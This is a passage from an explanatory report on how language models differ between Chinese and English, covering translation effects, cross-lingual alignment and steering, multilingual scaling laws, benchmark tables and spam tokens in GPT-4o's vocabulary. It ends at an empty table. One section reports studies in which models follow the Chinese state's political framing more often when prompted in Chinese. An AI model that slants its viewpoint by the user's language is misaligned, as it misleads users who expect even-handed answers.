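LocalGap also tended to rise with model size in the four model families that Zhang and colleagues compared. The rise was steepest in Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, gentle in Gemma 3 and nearly absent in Qwen 3. KnowledgeGap rose less steadily, and in Qwen 3.5 it peaked at around 9 billion parameters. A larger model may thus have a bigger gap between Chinese and English on questions about China, because its Chinese becomes good enough to express what it has learned.

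Extra training in a language can have the same result. All five models adapted to Greek, Polish, Persian or Arabic had a positive LocalGap in their language, while general models averaged below or near zero. The adapted models' KnowledgeGaps didn't all improve, so the training seems to have helped mainly with the language itself. None of the five had extra training in Chinese.

### How much comes from translation?

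The calculation assumes that translation leaves a question's difficulty unchanged. Serious mistranslation is unlikely, since native speakers rated only 2.4% of the Chinese questions' translations as poor. But a correct translation may still be harder than the original. A Chinese reader recognises 杯酒释兵权 as the story of how the first Song emperor persuaded his generals to give up their commands over wine. "Relieving the generals of their command with a cup of wine" is an accurate translation, but a model may have seen it far less often than the Chinese phrase.

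The direction of translation makes this worse. The culture-neutral questions began in English, while the questions about China began in Chinese. If models do better with original wording, English gets an unfair advantage on the first set and Chinese gets one on the second. Let p be the loss from weaker Chinese, k the true advantage in knowledge and t the advantage of original wording:

GlobalGap = −p − t

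LocalGap = −p + k + t

KnowledgeGap = k + 2t

The translation effect, t, shifts both gaps, in opposite directions. If t were 0.46 and there were no difference in command or knowledge, the gaps would be −0.46 and +0.46, which are almost exactly the Chinese averages.

An effect that large seems unlikely, judging by the medical tests by Yang and colleagues. On the scale used here, GPT-5 lost about 0.4 in Chinese on the test written in English and about 0.2 on the one translated from Spanish. The difference suggests that t is about 0.2, which would leave a true advantage in knowledge of about 0.5. The tests also differ in other ways, so this is only a rough estimate.

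Memorisation could also explain part of the Chinese-built models' larger gap, as with the 2018 competition questions. CMMLU is public, so models may have trained on its Chinese questions and answers but not on the new English translations.

Experiments that leave the question in English avoid much of this problem. In *x1*, Ye, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained models to choose which language to reason in. They had the models answer cultural questions in English and another language, then trained them on the reasoning that led to the better answer. On CulturalBench, a set of English questions about 45 regions, Qwen3-14B's score rose from 78.2% to 81.6%, while the larger Qwen3-32B gained only 0.7 points. Training on cultural examples may also have contributed, but the wording of the test questions can't explain the gain. In Kang and Kim's earlier experiment, telling a model to think in Chinese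 also raised its score on English questions about China, by 3 points.

*Cross-Lingual Consensus* (2026) also improved answers to cultural questions in English. The method compares a model's own answers in several languages, selects the ones that seem reliable, and uses them to train the model in its weaker languages. It uses no outside facts, so the model must already have had at least some of the knowledge missing from its earlier answers.

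The other main limit of *The Masked Advantage* is that every question was multiple choice. For most models, the researchers checked which option the model rated as most likely, without having it reason first or write an answer. The free-text ratings in CARE suggest that the local language also has an advantage in written answers, but they don't separate knowledge from command of the language.

### When the language changes the answer

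The questions so far had the same right answer in both languages, but when a question names no country, the language can change the answer. *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) found that models draw on different cultural information for the same question depending on its language. This can help a user in Shanghai who asks about school enrolment, but it could mislead an American student who writes in Chinese for practice.

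On political subjects, the language of the question may also change the viewpoint of the answer. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) tested nine models, and all of them followed the Chinese state's framing more often when prompted in Chinese, by 3 to 26 points. But in *It's the humans, not the data* (2026), Chinese prompts made five of seven models more favourable to China and two less favourable, a split that could easily be due to chance. Someone asking about a disputed event may want to ask in both languages and compare the answers.

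### Training that makes answers too similar

Researchers often treat different answers in different languages as a fault and train models to remove it, which is right for questions such as how much of the human body is water. But the correct emergency number depends on the country. It is 911 in the United States, while in mainland China it is 110 for the police and 120 for an ambulance.

Han, Agrawal and Briakou (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Alignment*, tested whether such training erases answers that ought to differ. They used a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model and six languages, including Chinese, and measured two changes from the original model:

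transfer = change in accuracy on a translated MMLU exam

localisation = change in accuracy on BLEnD

One study removed the country from the BLEnD questions, so the model had to infer the country from the language of the question. The study calls a fall in the localisation score "cultural erasure".

The researchers compared four ways of making a model handle different languages more similarly. One trains the model on English instructions and answers translated into the other languages. Another, MidAlign, also trains it to represent a sentence and its translation with similar numbers. A third, CLO, rewards answers in the language of the question and penalises answers in the wrong one. The fourth, English steering, needs no training. It takes the average difference between the model's internal numbers for English questions and for their translations, and adds it to the internal numbers while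 the model answers.

All four training methods raised the average exam score and lowered the average BLEnD score. MidAlign gained 2.3 points on the exam and lost 2.7 on BLEnD, while CLO gained 1.9 and lost 3.4. The training also made models choose American or British answers more often when the question was in another language.

The Chinese results are less alarming:

| Version of the model | Exam, in Chinese | BLEnD, in Chinese |
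|---|---|---|
| Original | 59.0% | 58.6% |
| Translated instructions | 60.4% | 58.2% |
| MidAlign | 61.3% | 58.1% |
| CLO | 61.0% | 57.9% |
| English steering | 58.9% | 56.6% |
| Original with Surgical Steering | 59.3% | 65.2% |

The three kinds of training lowered the Chinese BLEnD score by at most 0.7 points, compared with up to 7.2 in Arabic. A fall of 0.7 could be chance even though the Chinese test has 20,210 items, because BLEnD has only about 500 underlying questions for China, so many of the items must be variants of one another. The clearest loss in Chinese, 2 points, came from English steering, which didn't improve the exam score either.

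### Steering the model back

Han and colleagues propose a remedy called Surgical Steering, which makes two adjustments while the model answers. At layer 20 of the model's 48, it adds the English adjustment, which is meant to help with universal facts. At layer 28, it adds a second adjustment that pushes the model towards local answers. The researchers found this second adjustment by comparing the model's internal numbers for questions that named a country with those for the same questions without the country's name. They chose different layers because the two adjustments interfered with each other less in the deeper layers.

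Surgical Steering raised the original model's Chinese BLEnD score by 6.6 points. Almost all of that gain came from the local adjustment, which scored 65.1% by itself and did slightly better than the combination on the exam. Han and colleagues derived the local adjustment from BLEnD questions too, so it may work less well on other kinds of request.

The models trained to align languages improved less. With Surgical Steering, the CLO model reached 61.5% in Chinese, compared with 65.2% for the original model. Han and colleagues conclude that alignment permanently removes some cultural knowledge, but the knowledge may still be there in a form that this kind of steering can't reach. A simple check would be to give the aligned models the questions with "in China" left in. If they did as well as the original model, the training would have changed which country they assume rather than what they know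 about China.

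## Do larger models have smaller gaps?

A larger model usually does better in Chinese than a smaller one from the same family, but it also does better in English, so the gap between the two doesn't reliably shrink. How much size helps depends on the skill. As models grow, they get steadily better at predicting Chinese text, at about the same rate as English. Their grammar improves little beyond about 1.5 billion parameters. Their knowledge of Chinese facts improves a great deal, but a Chinese-built model can still beat a much larger English-centred one. On the Chinese culture questions in a 2024 test, Alibaba's 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 scored 30 out of 100, while Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored 23.

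### Competition for space

A model has a fixed number of parameters, so the languages in its training text share a limited capacity. Adding languages without enlarging the model tends to make it slightly worse at each one, which researchers call the curse of multilinguality. Cross-lingual transfer, in which learning one language improves a model's performance in another, counteracts this effect.

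Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, measured both effects. They ran 774 training experiments on models with 10 million to 8 billion parameters, some with a single language and others with up to 50 languages in equal shares. Their yardstick was loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. For any one language, they found that loss follows this law:

L = L∞ + A·K^φ / N^α + B·K^ψ / D^β

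Here N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text in that language, and K is the number of languages. L∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited size and text, since no model can predict language perfectly. The other letters are constants fitted to the results. The N term is the loss from limited size, and the D term is the loss from limited text.

The fitted value of φ is 0.11, so adding languages raises the size term. The value of ψ is −0.04, so adding languages slightly lowers the text term, because the model learns something useful from the other languages.

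The law also shows how much larger a model must be to take on more languages without getting worse. If the number of languages grows from K to rK, the size term stays the same when:

(rK)^φ / N′^α = K^φ / N^α, which gives N′ / N = r^(φ/α)

For four times as many languages, Longpre and colleagues put this ratio at 1.4, so φ/α is about 0.24. They also found that the total amount of text must grow 2.74 times. The same exponents give the other rows of this table:

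| Languages | Model size | Total text | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times as many | × 1.2 | × 1.7 | × 2.0 |
| 4 times as many | × 1.4 | × 2.7 | × 3.8 |
| 10 times as many | × 1.7 | × 5.3 | × 9.3 |

By this law, the curse is mild. A developer who adds Chinese to an English-only model needs to make it only about a fifth larger, provided there is enough text in both languages. Lack of capacity is therefore unlikely to be why a large model is weak in Chinese. But the law assumes equal shares of training text in each language, and most developers don't train that way. Longpre and colleagues note that only 8% of Llama 3's training text was in languages other than English.

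English also interfered with Chinese from early in training, and longer training didn't remove the problem. To measure how much one language helps another, the team compared a model trained on one language with a model trained half on that language and half on another. Suppose a Chinese-only model reaches a certain loss after 42 billion tokens. If English neither helped nor hurt, the mixed model would need 84 billion tokens to match it, half of them Chinese. The team estimates that the average is about 94 billion for two languages that share a script and 100 billion for two that don't. The interference between English and Chinese was much smaller in larger models, which is the best evidence in the study that size helps Chinese in particular.

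### Size doesn't make up for missing text

The team also fitted a law for models trained only on Chinese:

L = 1.08 + e^8.20 / N^0.46 + e^10.37 / D^0.46

Their collection contained 125 billion tokens of Chinese, which makes the text term about 0.25. Enlarging the model from 1 billion to 8 billion parameters lowers the size term from 0.26 to 0.10. Even an infinitely large model would lower the size term by only another 0.10, and the text term would stay at 0.25 because it doesn't depend on model size in this law. Four times as much Chinese text would cut the text term to 0.13. Extrapolating this far beyond 8 billion parameters is risky, but the form of the law is standard.

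The curves for models trained on a single language were nearly parallel for English, Chinese and four other languages. A larger model therefore predicts Chinese better, but its English improves at a similar rate.

### Grammar levels off early

Loss reflects everything that helps a model predict text, from grammar to the names of emperors. *ZhoBLiMP* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tests grammar separately, using about 35,000 pairs of nearly identical Chinese sentences in which only one is acceptable. For example, Chinese puts a measure word between a number and a noun. 八位舞者 ("eight dancers") is acceptable because 位 is a polite measure word for people, but 八条舞者 uses 条, which is for long, thin things such as rivers and fish. A model gets a pair right if it gives the acceptable sentence a higher average log-probability per token. Guessing would score 50%, and native speakers agreed with the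 answer key 94.6% of the time.

The researchers tested three Chinese-built model families (Qwen2.5, InternLM2.5 and Yi-1.5) and Google's Gemma 2. They also trained models from scratch on 3 billion tokens from Chinese books. The table gives the percentage of pairs each model got right.

| Family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 80.0 (0.5 billion) | 82.9 (32 billion) |
| InternLM2.5 | 76.1 (1.8 billion) | 80.5 (20 billion) |
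| Yi-1.5 | 81.7 (6 billion) | 81.9 (9 billion) |
| Gemma 2 | 78.1 (2 billion) | 78.5 (9 billion) |
| Trained on Chinese books | 80.3 (0.16 billion) | 83.0 (1.4 billion) |

Only InternLM2.5 kept improving with size above about 1.5 billion parameters. The largest Gemma and Yi models did slightly worse than smaller ones. The 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on books matched a Qwen model more than 20 times its size. On a similar English test, scores also levelled off between 400 million and 1 billion parameters, so extra size improves grammar little in either language.

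A few kinds of sentence were exceptions. "No one ate more than nine candies" sounds natural in Chinese, but "no one ate at least nine candies" doesn't. On pairs like this, Qwen2.5's score rose from 31.5% with 0.5 billion parameters to 71.2% with 32 billion. On sentences that leave out a repeated phrase, its score rose only from 51% to 54%, while people scored 92%. Liu and colleagues suggest that these sentences depend on context and implied meaning as well as grammar.

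These models are from 2024 and have at most 34 billion parameters, and newer ones may do better on the hard pairs. A score of 83% doesn't mean that a model writes ungrammatical Chinese 17% of the time. It may rate the wrong sentence as more likely because its words are more common, yet never write such a sentence.

### Facts need more room

Models keep gaining factual knowledge as they get larger. *Chinese SimpleQA* (He, Li and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,000 short questions in Chinese on six topics, including 323 on Chinese culture. It is modelled on SimpleQA, OpenAI's English test of factual knowledge, but its questions are new rather than translated.

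A language model drafted the questions from Wikipedia and similar sources, and people checked them. Each question had to have a single answer that wouldn't change over time. The team rejected "In what year did Zhu Qizhen ascend to the throne?" because this Ming emperor took the throne twice, in 1435 and 1457. They also dropped any question that four strong models, including GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B, all answered correctly. This makes the test harder, but it may lower those four models' scores more than other models' scores.

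Another language model marks each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The main score, the F-score, is the harmonic mean of the percentage of all questions the tested model got right and the percentage it got right among those it attempted. A model therefore scores higher if it declines a question than if it answers it wrongly. OpenAI's o1-preview got 63.8% of all questions right and 72.7% of those it attempted, for an F-score of 67.9.

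| Model | Parameters | All topics | Chinese culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 billion | 12.0 | 11.0 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 27.9 | 20.1 |
| Qwen2.5 | 14 billion | 37.2 | 30.2 |
| Qwen2.5 | 72 billion | 50.2 | 36.3 |
| InternLM2.5 | 7 billion | 25.7 | 25.5 |
| InternLM2.5 | 20 billion | 32.8 | 32.0 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 17.7 | 8.5 |
| Llama 3.1 | 70 billion | 40.2 | 22.9 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 141 billion | 27.6 | 10.6 |

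Qwen2.5's score quadrupled between 1.5 billion and 72 billion parameters, without levelling off early the way grammar scores did. Facts are probably harder to fit into a small model because each one has to be learned separately, whereas a grammatical rule applies to millions of sentences.

On Chinese culture, the mix of training text seems to matter more than size. Llama 3.1 70B beat Qwen2.5-14B by 3 points over all topics but trailed it by 7 on culture. Mixtral 8x22B, from the French company Mistral, has over 90 times as many parameters as the smallest Qwen model and scored more than twice as high overall, but no higher on culture. Because there were only 323 culture questions, the standard error of a score is about 2.5 points, so InternLM2.5-7B's narrow lead over Llama 3.1 70B could be chance. InternLM2.5-20B's 9-point lead is much less likely to be chance.

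Llama's particular weakness in Chinese culture also remained at the larger size, even though the larger model knew more about the subject. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 9 points lower on culture than overall, and the 70-billion-parameter model scored 17 points lower. On the log-odds scale used in *The Masked Advantage*, which is fairer when scores are very low, the shortfall is about 0.8 for both models.

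### Ranks on the English and Chinese tests

The two SimpleQA tests differ in difficulty, so subtracting a model's score on one from its score on the other doesn't measure its cross-lingual gap. Comparing the model's ranks is more useful. He et al. found that Doubao-pro-32k, from the Chinese company ByteDance, ranked 12th on the English test and 2nd on the Chinese one. GPT-4 fell from 3rd to 9th. o1-preview came first on both, but it scored 45.7 on questions about Chinese culture, while Doubao scored 61.8.

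The models also differed in how often they declined to answer. *KoSimpleQA* (2025), a Korean test of facts, reports that Llama 3.1 8B declined 89% of the questions on the English SimpleQA and got 9% wrong. On the Chinese test, it declined 9% and got 74% wrong. The 70-billion-parameter version declined 65% in English and again 9% in Chinese. The comparison is loose because two teams ran these tests, with different questions and perhaps different instructions. If it holds, both sizes of Llama are much less likely to decline questions they can't answer in Chinese than in English.

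Chinese SimpleQA is still in use, for example in the technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Wizwand's *Chinese Language Understanding on C-SimpleQA* and its companion *Factuality on SimpleQA* collect scores from February 2026 for six Chinese-built base models, meaning models not yet trained as chatbots. The sizes in the table are the developers' own figures.

| Model | Parameters | Chinese test | English test |
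|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 77.6 | 35.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 671 billion | 70.9 | 26.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 billion | 68.0 | 27.0 |
| GLM-4.5 | 355 billion | 70.1 | 30.0 |
| MiMo-V2 Flash | 309 billion | 61.5 | 20.6 |
| Step 3.5 Flash | 196 billion | 63.2 | 31.6 |

The largest model leads on both tests, and the two smallest rank last in Chinese. But Step 3.5 Flash, the smallest, ranks second in English and fifth in Chinese, and the reverse is true of DeepSeek V3.1, so ranks can change between the languages even among models from Chinese developers. The list has no American models, so we can't tell from it whether a very large English-centred model would now match these models on Chinese facts.

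### Longer answers about culture

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CultureSynth*, tested longer answers in seven languages, with about 600 questions in each. Language models wrote the questions and reference answers from Wikipedia pages. For each question, GPT-4o compared the tested model's answer with one from Gemma 2 27B and picked the better one or called a tie. The score is the net win rate:

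net win rate = (wins − losses) ÷ number of questions

It runs from −100% for a model that always loses to Gemma to 100% for one that always wins.

| Model | Chinese | French | Spanish | Average of seven languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | −85 | −97 | −96 | −96 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | −32 | −84 | −73 | −74 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −14 | −33 | −25 | −37 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 18 | 56 | 56 | 36 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −89 | −73 | −76 | −84 |
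| Llama 3.1 70B | −76 | −58 | −55 | −71 |
| Mistral 7B | −89 | −86 | −84 | −90 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | −29 | −80 | −76 | −68 |

Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters did far better in Chinese than Llama 3.1 with 70 billion, but Llama was well ahead in French and Spanish. Meta doesn't list Chinese among the languages that Llama 3.1 supports, which may explain much of the difference. Mistral Nemo also easily beat the larger Llama in Chinese, so this advantage isn't limited to models from Chinese developers.

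The 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored higher than the 3-billion-parameter one by 50 points in Chinese, 129 in Spanish and 140 in French. The small model was much stronger in Chinese than in the other languages, and extra size mainly helped the others catch up. This fits the idea that languages compete for a model's limited capacity, although the scores also depend on how good Gemma is in each language. In an English-centred model, the same effect would help Chinese catch up. Llama's results don't clearly show this, since its scores rose by 14 points in Chinese, 15 in French and 21 in Spanish.

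Zhang and colleagues conclude that a model needs about 3 billion parameters for basic cultural competence. That figure is too precise, because they tested no Qwen model between 0.5 billion and 3 billion, and Llama did very badly in Chinese even with 8 billion. The judging is also a weak point, because GPT-4o was both the judge and, in its ChatGPT version, the top-scoring model. However, a second judge, Qwen3-32B, agreed with it on 85% of comparisons and put the same model first. Oddly, Mistral Nemo, a French company's model, scored 51 points lower in French than in Chinese, so the judges may have been responding partly to length or style.

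### What size can and cannot replace

Much of larger models' advantage on Chinese SimpleQA comes from remembering more facts, many of which a search engine can supply. When He et al. added search results to the prompt, Qwen2.5-3B's score more than tripled, and GPT-4o's lead over it shrank from 42.4 points to 9.3. Nearly every model with search beat GPT-4o without it. For looking up a fact such as when a temple was built, a small model with search may be better than a large one without it.

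Size can also make up for some inefficiency in training, but a better-trained model can match a larger one. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that its base model matches V4-Pro on world knowledge with a third of the parameters. It has 552 billion, while Prothom Alo's *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model* gives V4-Pro's total as 1.6 trillion. The 552 billion excludes a separate memory module of 196 billion parameters, which brings the newer model to nearly half the size of V4-Pro. The result isn't specific to Chinese, but it shows that parameter counts from different generations aren't comparable.

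Greater size has not been a substitute for exposure to Chinese text in these tests. Llama 3.1 70B trailed much smaller models on Chinese culture. When size does help with questions about China, it can also widen the gap in favour of Chinese, as it did in most of the model families in *The Masked Advantage*.

Outsiders can't check whether larger models have smaller gaps among the leading American models, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish their models' sizes. Open models can be tested, but the largest in the size comparisons within families had 72 billion parameters, while Kimi K2.6 has 1 trillion, according to *Kimi K2.6 Challenges Open-Weights Champs*. Many recent models also use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so they have two sizes, total and active. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reports that Moonshot disclosed neither Kimi K3's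 active size nor its training data at launch. Even within an open family, the larger models may have learned from different text than the smaller ones. Liu and colleagues couldn't tell whether this was true of the families they tested, and they avoided the problem only by training their own models on the same books.

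## How much does the Chinese in the training text matter?

More Chinese text makes a model better at Chinese, but each addition helps less than the one before. A scaling law fitted to small models implies that doubling the Chinese share lowers the loss on Chinese text by about 7%. The share of Chinese alone doesn't predict how well a model will do, though. GPT-4o scored higher on the Chinese medical licensing examination than four of five models trained mainly on Chinese. The quality of the text matters too. Nearly half of the long Chinese phrases in GPT-4o's list of tokens are spam or otherwise useless, and OpenAI kept the same list for the GPT-5 series.

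### What developers have disclosed

Chinese made up a tiny share of the training text in early models. GPT-3's training text was about 93% English and about 0.1% Chinese, according to OpenAI's word counts from 2020. Meta's 2023 paper on Llama 2 reported 89.7% English and 0.13% Chinese. Word counts can understate Chinese, because a program that separates words by spaces can count a whole Chinese sentence as one word, but the share would be small however it was counted. For Llama 3, Meta reported only a combined figure of 8% for all languages other than English.

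OpenAI has since disclosed less. *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (Kazemi, Gerhardt and colleagues, 2024) quotes its statement about GPT-4, which said only that most of the training data was in English. OpenAI described the training data for gpt-oss, its 2025 open-weight models, as trillions of tokens of text with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge, and did not mention languages.

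Chinese developers are hardly more open about their training text. Wen-Yi and colleagues collected what five of them had written about it. Alibaba wrote that a "significant portion" of Qwen2's data was in English and Chinese. DeepSeek mentioned that its data also covered other languages. InternLM2's developers gave the most precise figure, saying that Chinese and English web pages together made up 86% of the total. Apertus, an open Swiss model from 2025, is more multilingual than most, with about 40% of its text in languages other than English.

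Even a small share of Chinese in the training data can be a lot of text. Llama 3 was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, and 1% of that is 150 billion, more than all the Chinese in the ATLAS experiments.

### A law for language shares

To measure how a language's share of the training text affects a model, researchers have to train many models that differ only in their training mix. For *Scaling Laws for Multilingual Language Models*, He, Benhaim and colleagues (2024) trained more than 100 models on 23 languages, ranging from 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters. They sorted the languages into five families, placing English with German, Dutch and Danish in the Germanic family and Chinese by itself in the Sino-Tibetan family.

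Their central assumption is that a language family's loss depends on its own share of the text, not on which languages make up the rest. In one test, they held the share of Romance languages such as Spanish and French fixed and varied the balance between Germanic and Slavic text, and the Romance loss barely changed. When they instead split the languages of India into two groups, more text for one group also helped the other, so the assumption works for families but not for closely related languages.

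The resulting law is:

Lᵢ = (Eᵢ + Aᵢ / N^αᵢ + Bᵢ / D^βᵢ) × pᵢ^(−γᵢ)

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the total amount of training text in all languages, and pᵢ is the fraction of that text that belongs to family i. The part in brackets is the loss of a model trained on that family alone. The exponent γᵢ sets how quickly the loss falls as the family's share rises, and it stayed the same across model sizes and amounts of text. It is 0.109 for Chinese and 0.068 for the Germanic family.

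Doubling the Chinese share multiplies the Chinese loss by 2^(−0.109), which is 0.927, a fall of about 7%. For a model with 397 million parameters and 50 billion tokens of text, the loss with only Chinese in the mix is 1.557. If the rest of the mix is Germanic, which on its own gives a loss of 2.829, the law predicts:

| Chinese share | Chinese loss | Germanic loss |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.81 | 2.88 |
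| 50% | 1.68 | 2.97 |
| 75% | 1.61 | 3.11 |

Raising the Chinese share of the training text from 25% to 50% lowers the Chinese loss by 7% and raises the Germanic loss by 3%. Raising it again to 75% lowers the Chinese loss by less and raises the Germanic loss by more. The two columns aren't comparable, because the loss per token depends on how the tokenizer splits each language.

### How much Chinese is best?

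A developer can use the law to choose the shares that give the lowest total loss, but only after deciding how much each language matters. When γ is small, the best share is roughly:

pᵢ ≈ wᵢ L\*ᵢ γᵢ ÷ Σ wⱼ L\*ⱼ γⱼ

Here wᵢ is the importance the developer gives to family i, and L\*ᵢ is the loss on that family when a model is trained on it alone. For a mix of only Chinese and Germanic text, a developer who cares equally about a 1% improvement in each should use about 60% Chinese. One who cares nine times as much about English should use less than 20%. A small Chinese share may therefore be a rational choice given the developer's priorities.

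With all five families, the best Chinese share was about 22%, compared with 13% if shares had followed the amount of text available. Shares calculated from the 85-million-parameter models gave the lowest total loss among the usual methods at 1.2 billion parameters, which is useful because small models take less compute to train. But the larger model is only about 14 times the size of the smaller one, less than the "several orders of magnitude" claimed in the abstract, and the gain over equal shares was less than 1%.

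The law fits well at the shares the researchers tested. They fitted it to shares of 25% and above, and it still predicts the Chinese loss to within about 1% at a share of 13%. It can't hold for very small shares, because the predicted loss grows without limit as the share approaches zero, while a model that guesses every token at random has a finite loss. Using the law to estimate the Chinese loss of Llama 2, whose training text was 0.13% Chinese, would be guesswork.

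The formula from He and colleagues also conflicts with ATLAS on whether more text can make up for a small share of Chinese, which matters for the largest models. The formula multiplies the whole loss by p^(−γ), including the part that no amount of text can remove. A model with 10% Chinese text would thus keep a loss 29% higher than an all-Chinese model of the same size, however much text both had read. In the ATLAS law, the loss depends on the amount of Chinese text, so a large enough collection makes up for a small share. The experiments by He and colleagues are too small to settle this, since they used about 50 to 100 billion tokens, while Alibaba trained Qwen2.5 on 18 trillion.

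A lower loss also doesn't guarantee that a model will answer any particular question correctly. In the CLKT_X experiment by Lasik and colleagues, models trained in Chinese on half of the invented people still did poorly on Chinese questions about the other half.

### Amount of text and national values

The training mixes of GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo are secret, so Kazemi and colleagues used each language's share of the world's websites as a stand-in for its share of the training text. They asked each model 94 questions from the World Values Survey in each country's local language and had it reply as a citizen of that country. They counted an answer as an error if it differed from the national average by at least half of that average.

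Across 21 country-language pairs, the share of websites in each language accounted for 72% of the variation in GPT-4-turbo's error rate and 44% of the variation in GPT-4o's. The drop suggests that OpenAI improved support for smaller languages by some means besides collecting more web pages. But languages with few websites also tend to be spoken in poorer countries, whose values may be harder to predict for other reasons.

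The 21 languages don't include Chinese, which Kazemi and colleagues left out of the results after finding that its error rate was unusually high even though it is one of the languages with the most text. The Chinese version of the survey lacked 18 of the questions, so the high error rate may be a poor measure of the models. Still, the correlation would probably have been weaker with Chinese included.

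### Does English text get in the way?

Adding English to a training mix reduces the Chinese share, which by itself raises the loss on Chinese text. Some researchers suspect that the English also does harm in other ways. *Curse of bilinguality* (Zhou and Matusevych, 2025) compared four Chinese-only models with four English–Chinese models on 55 tasks that test knowledge of the Chinese language. The Chinese-only models were consistently better on 12 tasks and the bilingual models on 4. Neither group was consistently better on the other 39.

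If the two groups were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 4 would still occur about 8% of the time. That figure is too low, because the same eight models were used in every test, so one unusually good or bad model could affect many tasks. Zhou and Matusevych also estimated how much each part of a sentence contributed to the output of one model of each kind. The pattern was more predictable in the Chinese-only model, and they suggest this may explain its better results.

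Comparing finished models can't prove that English caused the difference. The models may also differ in size, age, training method and, above all, the amount of Chinese they were trained on. A bilingual model trained on half as much Chinese may do worse even if the English did no harm. A fair test would train two models from scratch on the same Chinese text and add English to only one. ATLAS came closer to this and found interference, which weakened as the models' capacity grew.

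### What a model's origin does and doesn't predict

Developers don't disclose the mix of text they train on, so researchers often use a model's country of origin as a clue to it. Wen-Yi and colleagues tested how well this works by comparing six Chinese-built models with four Western ones, all with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on 21 languages and language variants. If Chinese developers had gathered text in all of China's languages, their models should do better than the Western ones in Tibetan, Uyghur and Kazakh as well as in Mandarin.

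One of their measures, information parity, compares how well a model predicts a text in English with how well it predicts the translation:

parity = total loss on the English text ÷ total loss on the translation

Parity is a model's total loss on the English version of a sentence divided by its total loss on the Chinese version, so losses of 60 and 75 give a parity of 0.8. Using the total for the whole sentence avoids most of the problems of comparing losses per token. On 997 translated sentences, every Chinese-built model had a higher parity in Simplified Chinese than every Western model. The Chinese-built models also did better as a group in Cantonese.

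They had no such advantage in the minority languages. Both groups had low parity in Tibetan and Uyghur, and in a reading test most models did little better than random guessing in Tibetan. In a third test, the models only had to name the language of a text. Most recognised at least three quarters of the Tibetan and Mongolian texts, but most failed on Uyghur and all did badly on Kazakh. Llama 3, an American model, did best on Uyghur.

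Wen-Yi and colleagues conclude that Chinese developers added Mandarin text but otherwise made much the same choices as Western ones, probably because both compete on the same international tests. DeepSeek, for example, reported R1's results on ten English benchmarks and three Chinese ones. The average parity of Chinese and Western models correlated at about 0.93 across languages. Some of that correlation was inevitable, because any model will do better in French than in a language with hardly any text online.

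The Chinese-built models' advantage in Mandarin isn't overwhelming either. They did better in Mandarin as a group on the reading test, but Google's Gemma 2 came first in many languages. The six Chinese-built models also aren't independent of one another, because DeepSeek made one by further training Llama and another by further training Qwen. The comparison therefore supports only the conclusion that a Chinese developer has probably used more Mandarin text, which doesn't make every Chinese-built model better at every task in Mandarin.

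### A medical examination in Chinese

A professional examination is a demanding test of whether more Chinese text gives a model more useful knowledge. Between August and October 2024, Yao, Duan and colleagues gave seven models the 600 multiple-choice questions from China's 2023 medical licensing examination, which has a pass mark of 60% (*Performance of Large Language Models in the Non-English Context*, 2025). They also wrote 100 new questions in the same style, in case the models had seen the real ones in training or could find them online.

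| Model | Main training language | Real examination | New questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan3-Turbo | Chinese | 86.7% | 87% |
| GPT-4o | English | 83.8% | 84% |
| ERNIE 3.5 | Chinese | 80.8% | similar |
| GLM-4 | Chinese | 79.3% | similar |
| Kimi | Chinese | 76.3% | 85% |
| Yi-large-turbo | Chinese | 69.0% | similar |
| Llama 3 70B | English | 48.0% | 74% |

The main training language doesn't predict how the models rank. GPT-4o came second, and the models trained mainly on Chinese differed from one another by nearly 18 points. Baichuan's lead over GPT-4o may be due to chance. Both models missed 35 questions. Baichuan alone missed another 45, and GPT-4o alone missed another 62. Two equally good models would differ by that much about one time in ten.

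When Yao and colleagues translated the questions into English, GPT-4o's score fell to 81%, so difficulty reading Chinese evidently wasn't holding it back. They therefore attribute the remaining difference to the content of the training text, such as traditional Chinese medicine and local patterns of disease. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain why GPT-4o had the highest score of all on the 28 questions about policy and ethics, with 24 right, when local knowledge should matter most there.

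Llama 3 did far worse on the real examination than on the new questions, and it did much better when the prompt included three worked examples. A lack of medical knowledge therefore can't fully explain its 48%. It may have misread some questions or had trouble with the format. Baichuan was specially trained on Chinese medical text, so it may have come first more because of the subject of that text than because of the total amount of Chinese in its training.

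### Spam in the token list

The usual method for building a token list starts with single bytes. It then repeatedly joins the pair of neighbouring tokens that appears most often in a sample of text, adding each joined pair to the list as a new token until the list is full. A long phrase therefore gets its own token only if it appears often in the sample.

Within days of GPT-4o's release in May 2024, a researcher named Cai posted its longest Chinese tokens online. More than 90 of the 100 longest came from spam websites, according to an MIT Technology Review article quoted in Language Log's *OpenAI's Chinese problem*. The longest advertised free pornography, according to the AI Incident Database's copy of the article. Experts told the magazine that OpenAI had probably not cleaned the data well enough. OpenAI did not answer the magazine's questions.

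*Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* gave stronger evidence for the finding. Six experts examined every token with more than two Chinese characters in GPT-4o's list and marked those that were undesirable, very uncommon or useless. A language model with access to search results then did the same for other developers' lists.

| Token list | Polluted tokens | Share of long Chinese tokens |
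|---|---|---|
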